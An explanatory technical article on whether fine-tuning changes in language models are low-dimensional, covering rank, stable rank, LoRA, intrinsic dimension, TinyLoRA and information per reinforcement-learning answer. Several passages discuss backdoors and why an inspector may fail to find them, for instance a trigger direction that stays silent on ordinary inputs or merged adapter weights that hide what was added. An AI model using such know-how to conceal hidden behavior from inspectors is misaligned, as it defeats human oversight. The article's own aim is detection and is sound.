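# How Low-Dimensional Are the Behavioral Changes That Fine-Tuning Introduces?

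## Weight updates, rank and four meanings of "low-dimensional"

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large, general body of data. A language model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning adjusts them again so that the model follows instructions, writes better code or refuses certain requests. It can also add unwanted behavior, either by accident, through bad data, or on purpose, as with a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

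Researchers often call the changes that fine-tuning makes "low-dimensional", meaning roughly that a few numbers or directions account for what looks like a change in billions of weights. If this were true in the right sense, it would help people check a model for hidden behavior, because they could examine those few directions one by one. But the term covers several different claims, and some are much easier to support than others.

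### How fine-tuning changes a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the making of a language model into pre-training, which produces a "base model", and post-training, which refines that model for its intended use. Fine-tuning belongs to the second stage and comes in two main kinds. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set them side by side. In supervised fine-tuning the developer collects prompts x together with good responses y, and adjusts the weights θ to make those responses more probable:

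minimize over θ: the average of −log π_θ(y | x)

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model with weights θ gives response y to prompt x. In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the response. The model generates its own, a reward function r scores it, and training makes high-scoring responses more frequent:

maximize over θ: the average of r(x, y), with y sampled from the model

The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the model's response probabilities drift from the starting model's. Neither this penalty nor the two objectives include a term for the number of directions in which the weights move.

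Either way, the result is a new set of weights. In full fine-tuning, where every weight may change, the difference between the new and old weights contains as many numbers as the model itself, which is 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. Some researchers treat all of those differences as one long vector, called the task vector. Others look at one weight matrix at a time, and most of the vocabulary of rank comes from this second approach.

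Current language models are nearly all transformers, stacks of similar blocks whose weights sit mostly in large matrices. Each block of GPT-3 has six. While the model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), each matrix W receives a list of numbers a, the activations, which make up the model's internal state at that point, and returns the product W·a. The weight update for that matrix is

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

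and, as Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, write it, the output for a given input a changes by exactly ΔW·a. Whatever fine-tuning has done to this one matrix acts through that product.

### A rank-1 update reads one direction and writes another

The simplest update that does anything at all has the form

ΔW = σuvᵀ

where u and v are vectors of length 1 and σ is a positive number. Every entry of the matrix is an entry of u times an entry of v times σ, so a matrix with millions of entries follows from two vectors and a scale. Multiply it by an input and the structure shows:

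ΔW·a = σu(v·a)

The product v·a is a single number that measures how far the input points along v. The update scales that number by σ and adds the result to the output along u. This is why the usual shorthand is that a rank-1 update "reads" one input direction and "writes" one output direction.

For example, in two dimensions, let v = (0.6, 0.8), u = (0, 1) and σ = 5. For the input (3, 4), v·a is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, and the output shifts by (0, 25). For the input (4, −3), which has the same length, v·a is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, and the output does not shift. An update can therefore be large and still do nothing on almost every input. If v lined up with a direction that only a backdoor's trigger puts into the activations, the fine-tuned matrix would produce the same output as the original on any input without the trigger.

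### Singular values, rank and stable rank

Any matrix splits into pieces of this kind. The singular value decomposition writes

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

with the singular values σ in descending order, the input directions v all perpendicular to one another, and the output directions u likewise. The rank of the matrix is the number of singular values that are not zero, which is the number of independent directions in which it acts.

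Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, point out that a tiny perturbation can change a matrix's rank. For example, adding a little random noise to every entry of a 4096×4096 matrix of rank 1 raises its rank to 4096, although its effect on any ordinary input stays practically the same. Training and rounding both leave noise of this kind. The exact rank of an update from full fine-tuning is therefore close to useless as a description, so researchers use measures that give more weight to large singular values than to small ones.

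One of these is stable rank. The monograph *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) gives the two facts it needs. The squared size of a matrix, meaning the sum of the squares of all its entries, equals the sum of its squared singular values. Dividing that sum by the largest squared singular value gives

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

which is never below 1 and never above the rank. Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and one hundred singular values of 1. Its rank is 101. Its squared size is 100 + 100 = 200, so its stable rank is 200/100 = 2. Half of the squared size sits in a single direction.

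The stable rank is one over the share of squared size that the top direction holds, so it does not depend on how the rest is spread. A matrix with only two singular values, both 10, also has stable rank 2. Two directions describe this second matrix completely, while in the first matrix the top two hold 50.5% of the squared size and it takes 81 to reach 90%. The gap between rank and stable rank can be even wider. Ipsen and Saibaba give the example of a matrix whose singular values halve at each step (1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on), which has full rank at any size but a stable rank below 4/3.

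A subtler limitation is that singular values measure an update by itself, while its effect also depends on the inputs. A direction with σ = 10 and v·a = 2 contributes a change of size 20, whereas one with σ = 1 and v·a = 50 contributes a change of size 50. Ipsen and Saibaba show that multiplying a matrix by an invertible one preserves its rank but can push its stable rank to the maximum or minimum. Stretching the coordinates of the activations is one such multiplication. A low stable rank thus means that the update is concentrated *in weight space*, but showing that its effects are also concentrated takes a further step.

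(Ipsen and Saibaba also use "intrinsic dimension" for a relative of stable rank that applies to certain symmetric matrices. In the fine-tuning literature the same words mean something unrelated, the smallest number of trainable parameters, mapped at random into the full weight space, that reaches a set share of full performance.)

### LoRA: low rank by construction

Full fine-tuning of a large model is expensive, which is why most people who fine-tune on modest hardware use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrix W₀ and trained only an added product of two thin matrices:

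W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r, and A is r × k, where r is small. The constant α scales the update. A starts random and B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Only B changes in the first step, because the gradient for A contains B as a factor and is therefore zero.

The rank of BA cannot exceed r because the input has to pass through A, which returns only r numbers. Thinking Machines' technical article *LoRA Without Regret* writes BA as a sum of r rank-1 pieces, each a column of B times a row of A. This is the read-and-write picture repeated r times, except that the directions need not be perpendicular. *SOS-LoRA* (2026) points out that if A returns the same r numbers for two inputs, LoRA adds the same change to both outputs, however much the inputs otherwise differ.

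A 4096×4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-8 LoRA for it has 4096×8 numbers in B and 8×4096 in A, for a total of 65,536, or 1/256 as many. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives the general formula, in which a rank-r LoRA replaces d×k entries with (d + k)r trainable parameters.

Two rank-8 updates can add up to one of rank 16, so the updates those 65,536 parameters can describe do not form a flat slice of weight space with 65,536 dimensions. On a flat slice through the origin, the sum of any two points stays on the slice. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) lists the rule that the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. A variant called ReLoRA uses this by repeatedly training a rank-r update, folding it into the weights and starting a fresh one, so that after N rounds the total update can have rank N×r.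 Even before any training, then, having few parameters is different from having few directions.

Rank counts directions within a single matrix, and a model has hundreds of matrices, so "rank 1" does not mean one number or one direction for the whole model. Thinking Machines count 3 million parameters in a rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) put rank-1 adapters on seven matrices in every layer of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model. Each adapter's activity on a token is a single number, v·a in the notation above, but there are 448 adapters, so describing what the whole LoRA does on one token takes 448 numbers. That is far fewer than 32 billion, but an inspector who wanted a single measure of bad behavior would still have to work out how to get one from them.

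### Four questions

Someone who says that fine-tuning is low-dimensional may be answering any of these:

1. Does some small set of numbers exist whose adjustment is enough to produce the behavior?
2. Does ordinary training, with every weight free to move, arrive at a solution of that kind?
3. When the fine-tuned model runs, does the behavior pass through a few activation directions, that is, directions in the model's internal state whose strength goes with the behavior?
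4. Can an inspector who does not know in advance what to look for find them?

A single rank-8 LoRA that learns a task shows that a rank-8 solution to that task exists. Measurements of intrinsic dimension also bear on whether low-dimensional solutions exist, as do theorems about which models adapters of a given rank can represent, such as those in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2023).

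None of this shows whether unconstrained training produces low-rank updates. A network with billions of weights generally has many settings that do a given task about equally well, and the objectives for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do not distinguish between an update of rank 8 and one of rank 4000. The training algorithm might still favor low rank. Finding out requires running full fine-tuning and measuring ΔW. LoRA runs cannot be used to test this, because their updates have low rank whatever the task. Hu and colleagues presented low rank in weight updates as a hypothesis, which their method then imposes. Even if full fine-tuning produces a full-rank ΔW, the task may not have needed full rank.

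Now suppose that training does produce a low-rank update in every matrix. Does the behavior then run through a few activation directions? For one matrix the answer is partly yes, since whatever BA adds to the output is a combination of the r columns of B. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) nevertheless warns that the change in activations may have an effective rank well above r. Applied to the output of a single adapted matrix, that cannot be right. Applied to the change that builds up over many layers, it can. The next matrix in line receives an altered input a′ in place of a, so its output changes by

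ΔW·a′ + W_base·(a′ − a)

and the second term carries the earlier change through the original weights. Between the matrices sit nonlinear functions, which bend the difference one way for one input and another way for the next. A few hundred rank-1 updates could in this manner push activations in a few hundred directions or more.

A full-rank weight update can also produce a low-dimensional behavioral change. If the inputs that bring out a behavior all produce nearly the same activation vector a, then ΔW·a is nearly the same vector each time, and the behavior may depend on that one direction. Because the rank of ΔW doesn't determine how many directions a behavior depends on, finding out takes an experiment on the running model. Preferably, the experiment removes the direction to see whether the behavior stops, since a direction can rise and fall with a behavior without causing it.

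Finally, a behavior may depend on a single direction that nobody can find. Zhong and Raghunathan describe what an inspector needs for two broad ways of searching. Methods based on activations need data in which the behavior occurs. For a backdoor, that means inputs containing the trigger, which the inspector lacks, and on other inputs v·a may stay close to zero. Methods based on weight differences don't need such data, but they do need the base model's weights to subtract. If a developer adds BA into W₀ and releases only the resulting matrix, a recipient cannot tell from it which part is new.

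With both sets of weights, the inspector can compute ΔW and decompose it. This gives a list of directions for each of several hundred matrices, ordered by singular value. The directions are unlabeled, so someone still has to work out what each one does. The order reflects how strongly fine-tuning changed the weights along each direction, so a harmful behavior could be at the top of a list or far down it, below larger changes in tone and formatting.

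## Intrinsic dimension: how few parameters are enough

The easiest of the four questions to test is whether a small set of numbers can produce a behavior at all. A task's intrinsic dimension is the size of the smallest such set when training can move the weights only along random directions. For some fine-tuning tasks it is a few hundred, and a related method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on school maths problems by 15 points by adjusting only 13 numbers. A low intrinsic dimension is evidence that a very large number of different changes to the model would have worked, not that fine-tuning changes it in only a few places.

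### Training along random directions

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, devised the measurement for networks that start from random weights. Call the starting point θ₀, a list of D weights. They drew a random D × d matrix P, froze it, and wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where z is a list of d numbers. Only z trains. It starts at zero, so the network starts at θ₀, and each entry of z moves all D weights at once in fixed random proportions. They repeated this with larger and larger d until the network reached 90% of the performance that ordinary training gives. They chose 90% because the dimension needed for a full match varied widely and could come close to D.

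The intrinsic dimension of Li and colleagues' toy problem can be calculated by hand. The problem is to find 1,000 numbers such that the first 100 sum to 1, the next 100 sum to 2, and so on, for ten conditions in all. From any solution, there are 990 independent ways to change the numbers without breaking a condition, such as raising one number in a group and lowering another by the same amount. The solutions therefore form a flat 990-dimensional set, and the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10. In their experiment, solutions first appeared at d = 10.

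In three-dimensional space, a random infinite line almost surely hits a given infinite plane but misses a given line. More generally, in a space of D dimensions, a random flat slice of d dimensions almost surely meets a flat set of s dimensions if d + s is at least D, and almost surely misses it otherwise. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this by defining the intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional slice meets the set with probability 1. The paper calculates this dimension for a network with one hidden layer of M neurons that has to imitate a smaller one with R neurons on inputs of length k. With unlimited data, it lies between R(k − 2) + M and R(k + 1) + M. For M = 1,000, R = 10 and k = 100, that is between 1,980 and 2,010, in a network with 102,000 weights.

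Their definition also sets the intrinsic dimension to the full D if all the solutions lie within some finite distance of the origin, however many dimensions the solution set has locally, because a random slice might miss them. The experimental version is less strict because it also counts near-solutions, but it still depends on where training starts, as *The Goldilocks Zone* points out. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model, so an intrinsic dimension measured in fine-tuning describes the task and the model together.

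On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, Li and colleagues measured an intrinsic dimension of about 750 for a network with 199,210 weights. Across twenty networks of different widths and depths, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly every extra weight therefore added a dimension to the set of solutions without adding a constraint on the weights. When they shuffled the labels, so that the network had to memorize 50,000 arbitrary answers, the intrinsic dimension rose to 190,000.

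### A few hundred numbers for a pretrained model

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to language models. One of the tasks was MRPC, in which the model learns from about 3,700 sentence pairs to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. RoBERTa-Large, which has roughly 355 million weights, reached the 90% threshold with 322 trainable numbers, or with 207 when some of them set a separate scale for each layer.

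Smaller or less thoroughly pretrained models needed more parameters. With the layer scales, RoBERTa-Base needed 896, BERT-Large 1,037 and BERT-Base 1,608. Across a wider collection of models, larger ones also tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks at intervals. The intrinsic dimension kept falling as pretraining continued, although pretraining included none of the six tasks.

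The 90% threshold is more lenient than it sounds. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, a model needs only 76.5% to meet the threshold. On a yes-or-no task, where guessing gives 50%, that is about three quarters of the possible improvement over guessing. The figure of 200 is therefore the number of parameters needed to do the task fairly well.

They also drew a consequence for generalization, meaning how well a model does on examples it has not trained on. A model that follows from d numbers at fixed precision can only be one of a limited number of models, so if one of them fits m training examples, luck is an unlikely explanation. In symbols,

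test error ≤ training error + O(√(d/m))

where O hides a constant. For d = 207 and m = 3,700 the square root is about 0.24. With all 355 million weights in place of d it would be about 310, which is useless as a limit on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. But the bound covers only models that someone has actually trained in the small subspace. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had proved that ordinary training stays in one.

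### Thirteen parameters

The most extreme result so far comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Even a rank-1 LoRA has millions of parameters in a model of this size, so they built a smaller adapter, TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

Σ holds the r largest singular values of the original matrix W, and U and V hold the corresponding singular vectors. Each P is a fixed random r × r matrix, and only the numbers v₁ to v_u are trained. Different weight matrices can share the same v, so the whole model can have as few as one trained parameter. Morris and colleagues used r = 2 in their main experiments because larger values gave worse results. With r = 2, the update to each matrix has rank at most 2.

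Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, with a reward for each correct final answer. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters, which take up 26 bytes, and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning with the same adapters reached only 83% and 84%, respectively. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to a model having to absorb much less information from rewards than from written solutions. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five.

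The 76% baseline comes from the paper's text and its GSM8K figure. A separate table, for models trained on harder problems and tested on six maths benchmarks, lists the untrained 7B model at 88.2% on GSM8K and the 13-parameter version at 91.8%. Against that baseline the gain is 3.6 points instead of 15. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the table gives

| Trained parameters | Average score |
|---|---|
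| 0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 53.2 |
| all 7.6 billion | 55.2 |

so 13 parameters recover about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and 196 recover 87%. Morris and colleagues took the first and last rows from an earlier study, SimpleRL-Zoo. According to Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, that study trained base models. The two end rows may therefore describe a different starting model from the rows between them, which would make both percentages unreliable.

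The broader finding has support independent of that table. Kulkarni and colleagues ran their own version of TinyLoRA on ten models from four families, with between 1 and 256 parameters. They also tested a method that doesn't use gradients. It tries values for v, counts how many problems the model solves with them, fits a statistical model to the scores so far, and uses the statistical model to choose the next values. With four or fewer parameters, this method matched or beat reinforcement learning, using about 30% as much computation.

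Such small updates have also revived the generalization bound. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, count the bits C in the compressed update. Leaving out smaller terms, their result for m training problems is

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − √(C·ln 2 / 2m)

Thirteen 16-bit parameters take up 208 bits, and GSM8K has 7,500 training problems, so the penalty would be about 10 percentage points. For a LoRA with 3 million 16-bit parameters, the same formula gives a penalty of over 4,000 points, which is too large to guarantee any accuracy. Zhu and colleagues obtained guarantees 9–51% above the base model's accuracy in four domains, including maths and programming.

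To get this result, they first trained an ordinary LoRA by reinforcement learning and then trained a TinyLoRA model to imitate it. This gave higher rewards than training the TinyLoRA model directly by reinforcement learning. So a small solution can exist but be easier to reach by training a larger adapter first.

### Had pretraining already supplied the skill?

A method for solving word problems cannot fit into 26 bytes, so nearly everything the trained model uses must already be in the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may already be there and that training may only need to change the style of answering, for instance towards longer solutions. They also mention evidence that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. On this reading, the small number of parameters measures how little change is needed to bring out a skill, which could itself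 be arbitrarily complex.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, offer the most direct evidence for it. They trained LoRAs on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks in 18 models, then replaced what each adapter adds to a matrix's output with its average over inputs, so that the adapter added the same vector for every question. This kept 85% of the gain on average. They also trained constant vectors directly, one per layer, and reached a mean accuracy of 0.746, compared with 0.745 for a rank-8 LoRA and 0.620 for the untrained models. Because a constant vector doesn't depend on the question, any difference between the model's answers to two questions must come from the frozen weights.

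If this reading is right, content the model did not learn in pretraining should be harder to add in this way. When Gröger and colleagues tested arbitrary rules, such as a letter cipher, the averaged vector kept 74% of the gain, compared with 92% for rules the model could already follow, such as repeating the last word of the input. They also tested OLMo-2-7B at different stages of pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, a LoRA could get the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but constant vectors could do so for only 7 or 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods did equally well. Li and colleagues' shuffled-label result fits the same pattern, since memorizing labels the starting network could not have known took 190,000 dimensions.

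The evidence does not fully support the claim that fine-tuning only brings out what is already there, however. Gröger and colleagues also trained constant vectors on the arbitrary rules from the start, instead of averaging a finished LoRA, and these vectors did as well as LoRA. One vector per layer still amounts to tens of thousands of numbers, which is plenty of room for a small lookup table that would not fit in thirteen numbers.

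Another way to separate skill from style is to look at which answers change. Gan and Isola (2026) did this in *Neural Thickets* for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K. They made 3,000 versions of the model by adding random noise to all the weights, kept the 50 that scored best on a small training set, and combined their answers to each test problem by voting. This ensemble reached 86.7% accuracy. On 19.0% of the problems, it fixed only the format of an answer the original model had already found, and on 12.3% it corrected a wrong answer. Most of the improvement was therefore in formatting, but some was in problem-solving. Voting among 50 models itself raises accuracy, so the changed weights don't account for all of the 12.3%.

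### Low intrinsic dimension means many solutions

Gan and Isola randomly perturbed the weights of pretrained models, with no training in the usual sense, and some of the resulting models were better than the originals. This is surprising in a space of billions of dimensions, and it can only happen if improvements are common near the pretrained weights. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, they found that the share of random perturbations that improve a task rises with model size. Most of the improved models were better at one task and worse at others.

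Intrinsic dimension measures the same abundance in a different way. Suppose only one setting of the weights solved a task. A random slice of 200 dimensions through a space of 355 million would have no chance of containing it. If random slices of 200 dimensions nearly always contain a solution, the solutions must extend through almost all of the remaining dimensions. Li and colleagues checked that the outcome does not hang on a fortunate choice of P: repeated draws gave similar performance, while changing d made a great difference. The smaller the intrinsic dimension, the larger the set of solutions. (Larger in dimension, that is. Li and colleagues are careful to add that their measurements say nothing about its volume.)

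In the toy problem, knowing that the intrinsic dimension is 10 would not help an inspector work out where a particular change lies. Ordinary gradient descent adds the same amount to all 100 numbers in a group, because each affects the sum equally, so it moves along exactly ten directions, one per group. Training in a random ten-dimensional slice corrects the same ten sums, but the directions available to it are nearly perpendicular to those ten. It almost always has to move more than ten times as far, and over 99% of the squared length of its change lies in directions that have no effect on any sum. A new draw of P gives a different change, though the intrinsic dimension is 10 in every case.

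In real networks, too, different changes can produce the same behavior, and which change occurs depends on the training method. Gröger and colleagues trained both LoRAs and updates with no limit on rank to produce behaviors such as answering in a given language. The unrestricted updates had a median stable rank of 47 and worked as well as the LoRAs. A single LoRA can also contain more than one change that produces its result. On the 17 tasks, the average vector alone kept 85% of the gain, and the adapter with that vector removed still kept 61%.

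The argument applies only partly to TinyLoRA, because the subspace it trains in is not fully random. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random, but they act within the two strongest singular directions of each original matrix, which leaves four adjustable numbers per matrix and several hundred in the whole model. TinyLoRA's success shows that solutions are plentiful within that chosen region, but not that 13 directions drawn at random from all 7.6 billion dimensions would work as well. It also does not show that full fine-tuning stays in the region, and reinforcement learning in fact produces high-rank updates when nothing limits their rank.

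Showing that a behavior depends on particular directions requires evidence that those directions work and that an equal number of random ones do not. Measurements of intrinsic dimension use random directions, so they cannot provide this comparison.

### The intrinsic dimension of representations

Some researchers use "intrinsic dimension" for a property of a model's activations instead of its weights. *Less is More* (2025) measures it locally, from the distances between each activation vector and its two nearest neighbors. If points are spread evenly over n dimensions, the second neighbor is more than μ times as far away as the first with probability μ⁻ⁿ. The median ratio of the two distances is therefore 2 on a line but only about 1.07 in ten dimensions. Fitting this formula to the observed ratios gives an estimate of n. The method requires no training, task or performance threshold.

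The two quantities measure different things, but they are easy to confuse because both can fall during fine-tuning or pretraining. In one experiment in *Less is More*, after RoBERTa-Base was trained further on customer-service-style dialogues, the local dimension of its activations dropped by 1.19 standard deviations on held-out dialogues of the same kind. It changed by 0.1 or less on Wikipedia and Reddit text. A measurement like this could help someone guess what kind of data a model was trained on, if they have similar data to run through it.

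Activations with a local dimension of 10 could still wind through hundreds of directions, so a low local dimension would not provide a short list of directions to check. A coiled wire, for example, has a local dimension of 1 because one number locates any point along it, but it runs through all three directions of space.

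## When a low-rank update is enough to learn a task

Limiting the number of trainable parameters is different from limiting the rank of the update, and a task that can be learned under one restriction may not be learnable under the other. The random updates in intrinsic-dimension experiments have few trainable parameters but almost surely full rank, while a rank-1 LoRA has millions of trainable parameters but changes each matrix in only one direction.

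The rank a task needs seems to depend more on how much new information the training supplies than on how hard the task is. Rank-1 updates have matched full fine-tuning on difficult mathematics when the only feedback was whether each answer was right. Supervised fine-tuning on a large dataset needs a higher rank because a low-rank adapter doesn't have enough capacity to learn all the information in the data. The main reported exception involves multi-step customer-service procedures, and it may be due to the learning rate rather than the rank.

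### The hypothesis behind LoRA

Aghajanyan and colleagues found that language models have low intrinsic dimensions. By analogy, Hu and colleagues hypothesized that weight updates also have a low "intrinsic rank". To test this, they trained LoRAs of different ranks for GPT-3 on two tasks, including WikiSQL, which involves turning questions into database queries.

"LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" put adapters only on attention matrices, which move information between tokens. With adapters on two of the four attention matrices in each layer, rank 1 reached 73.4% accuracy on WikiSQL and rank 64 reached 73.5%, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning. With adapters on only one of those two matrices, rank 1 reached 68.8% and no tested rank up to 64 exceeded 70.5%. Adapting a second matrix therefore helped more than raising the rank of the first from 1 to 64.

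They also compared the input directions that a rank-8 adapter and a rank-64 adapter learned. Only the strongest direction clearly overlapped, so they suggested that the others might be mostly noise. The limited overlap could also mean that many different directions would have worked, as the intrinsic-dimension results suggest.

Hu and colleagues did not expect small ranks to be enough for every task. They gave the example of a task in a different language from the one used in pretraining, where retraining the whole model could well do better.

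### The rank needed to reproduce any model exactly

*The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, by Yuchen Zeng and Kangwook Lee, gives a mathematical answer to the more demanding question of what rank of update would let a frozen model imitate another model exactly on every input.

The idea is easiest to see in a network with no nonlinear functions, where L layers simply multiply the input by L matrices in turn. The whole network then amounts to a single matrix, the product of all of them. Let E be the difference between the target matrix and this product. An adapter of rank R in one layer can change the product by a matrix of rank R at most, so adapters in all L layers can change it by a matrix of rank RL. Zeng and Lee prove that, under mild conditions, the best adapters achieve everything this limit allows. The error that remains is the singular value of E numbered RL + 1, the first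 one beyond the budget. An exact match therefore needs

R ≥ (rank of E) / L

If E is a 4096×4096 matrix of full rank and the network has 32 layers, rank 128 in each layer is enough.

"The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation" proves that, for nonlinear fully connected networks, a rank equal to the network's width times the target's depth divided by the frozen network's depth is enough. For example, a frozen network with 32 layers of width 4096 can imitate any 4-layer network of the same width with adapters of rank 512. For a transformer imitating another of the same size, a rank of half the embedding size (the number of values that represent each token) is enough, which is 2048 for an embedding size of 4096. A rank-2048 adapter for a 4096×4096 matrix has (4096 + 4096) × 2048 = 16,777,216 parameters, as many as the matrix, so LoRA saves no parameters at this rank.

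The theorem must cover every possible target, including models unrelated to the frozen one. Fine-tuning usually aims for something much closer to the starting model, and many different models would be good enough. Zeng and Lee also say that their results concern only whether suitable adapters exist, not whether training finds them. The theorem's practical lesson is that rank adds up across layers.

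### Supervised fine-tuning and storage

Thinking Machines tested how the LoRA rank needed depends on the amount of training data. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models both with LoRA, at ranks from 1 to 512, and with full fine-tuning, making one pass through an instruction-following dataset and part of a reasoning dataset. For each condition, they tried a range of learning rates and kept the best. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so comparing the two methods at the same rate would have put one at a disadvantage.

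High-rank LoRAs reduced the loss at about the same pace as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank LoRAs kept up at first and then fell behind, with the lowest ranks falling behind soonest. Their loss kept falling after that, but more slowly. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning.

This parity depended on which matrices had adapters. Thinking Machines got much worse results from adapting only the attention matrices than from adapting the MLP matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of a model's weights. A rank-256 LoRA on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 LoRA on the MLP matrices, although the two had about the same number of parameters (0.25 and 0.24 billion).

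Thinking Machines think an adapter falls behind because it runs out of capacity. They assumed that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, a figure from earlier work on whole models. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how many bits per parameter adapters can store. They trained LoRAs to memorize sequences of 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. Random sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them.

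A rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 2.2 bits per parameter, and 2.5 with longer training. On a much smaller model, rank 1 stored 2.4 bits per parameter, rank 16 stored 3.4, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. At nearly equal parameter counts, adapters on MLP matrices stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters on attention matrices, consistent with Thinking Machines' results. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports the same pattern with meaningful text, where a LoRA of a given rank saturates as the amount of material grows and a higher rank moves the saturation point.

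The total loss during the first pass through a supervised dataset is an upper limit on the information it contains, which for language-model data is around 1 bit per token. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, which can store about 6 million bits, enough for about 6 million tokens of training text. Learning a task takes less capacity than this limit implies, since a model can learn to answer well without memorizing every word of its examples. Thinking Machines says how much less is an open question.

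### One bit per answer in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines found that even rank 1 was enough. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the maths datasets GSM8K and MATH, which is harder, rewarding correct answers. They chose Llama over Qwen because Qwen's pretraining data had included material that improves its maths. With each method at its best learning rate, rank-1 LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning, to within the noise of the runs. In larger runs with Qwen3-8B on the DeepMath dataset, LoRAs of different ranks and full fine-tuning had almost identical learning curves. Li and colleagues' survey of low-rank adaptation cites an earlier case in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when LLaMA-7B learned from human ratings.

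Thinking Machines had expected this from a count of bits. In the MATH experiment the model trained on about 10,000 problems and gave 32 answers to each. If each answer yields one bit of information, right or wrong, the whole of training supplies

10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 LoRA has 3 million parameters, nearly ten times that number. At 2 bits per parameter, it can hold 6 million bits, almost twenty times as much. Even the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, involved only 5.3 million answers, which would just fit at one bit each.

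The assumption of one bit per answer comes from the form of the training step. In the policy-gradient methods that most developers use, each answer moves the weights in the direction that makes that answer more probable, multiplied by the advantage, a number for how much better the answer scored than the average. The direction depends on the answer and the current model but not on the reward, so all the information about the reward function enters through the advantage, and a right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per answer.

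An answer often supplies less than one bit, because it yields a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 90%, an answer yields 0.47 bits on average, and if the model never succeeds, it yields none. The thirteen trained parameters that were enough for the gains on school maths described earlier hold only 208 bits. The figure of 320,000 is therefore an upper limit, and the task may require far less.

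The limit also does not apply to every method called reinforcement learning, as Thinking Machines acknowledge. In *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a reflection on a first attempt, then makes new attempts without seeing the reflection. Each token of the new attempts is scored using the predictions the model makes when it can see the reflection, so the amount of information grows with the length of the answer.

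A subtler problem is that the argument covers only information about the reward, while training can write other information into the weights. When a model answers correctly, the update makes the whole answer, which may be many tokens long, more probable. To measure this effect, Tan and colleagues trained the same rank-4 LoRA on three-digit additions by supervised fine-tuning and by GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question. Both reached about 94% accuracy, but supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples, while GRPO stored about 57.

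A second task also contained planted secrets, which were questions such as a particular user's code, each with a random two-digit number as the answer. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the secret bits, and GRPO stored none. Even when a secret appeared 64 times in the data, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 answers to it during GRPO training were right. So reinforcement learning can store text that the model already tends to produce, but it teaches very little that the model would have to guess. One bit per answer is a fair estimate for what the model has to guess, but too low for text it already tends to produce.

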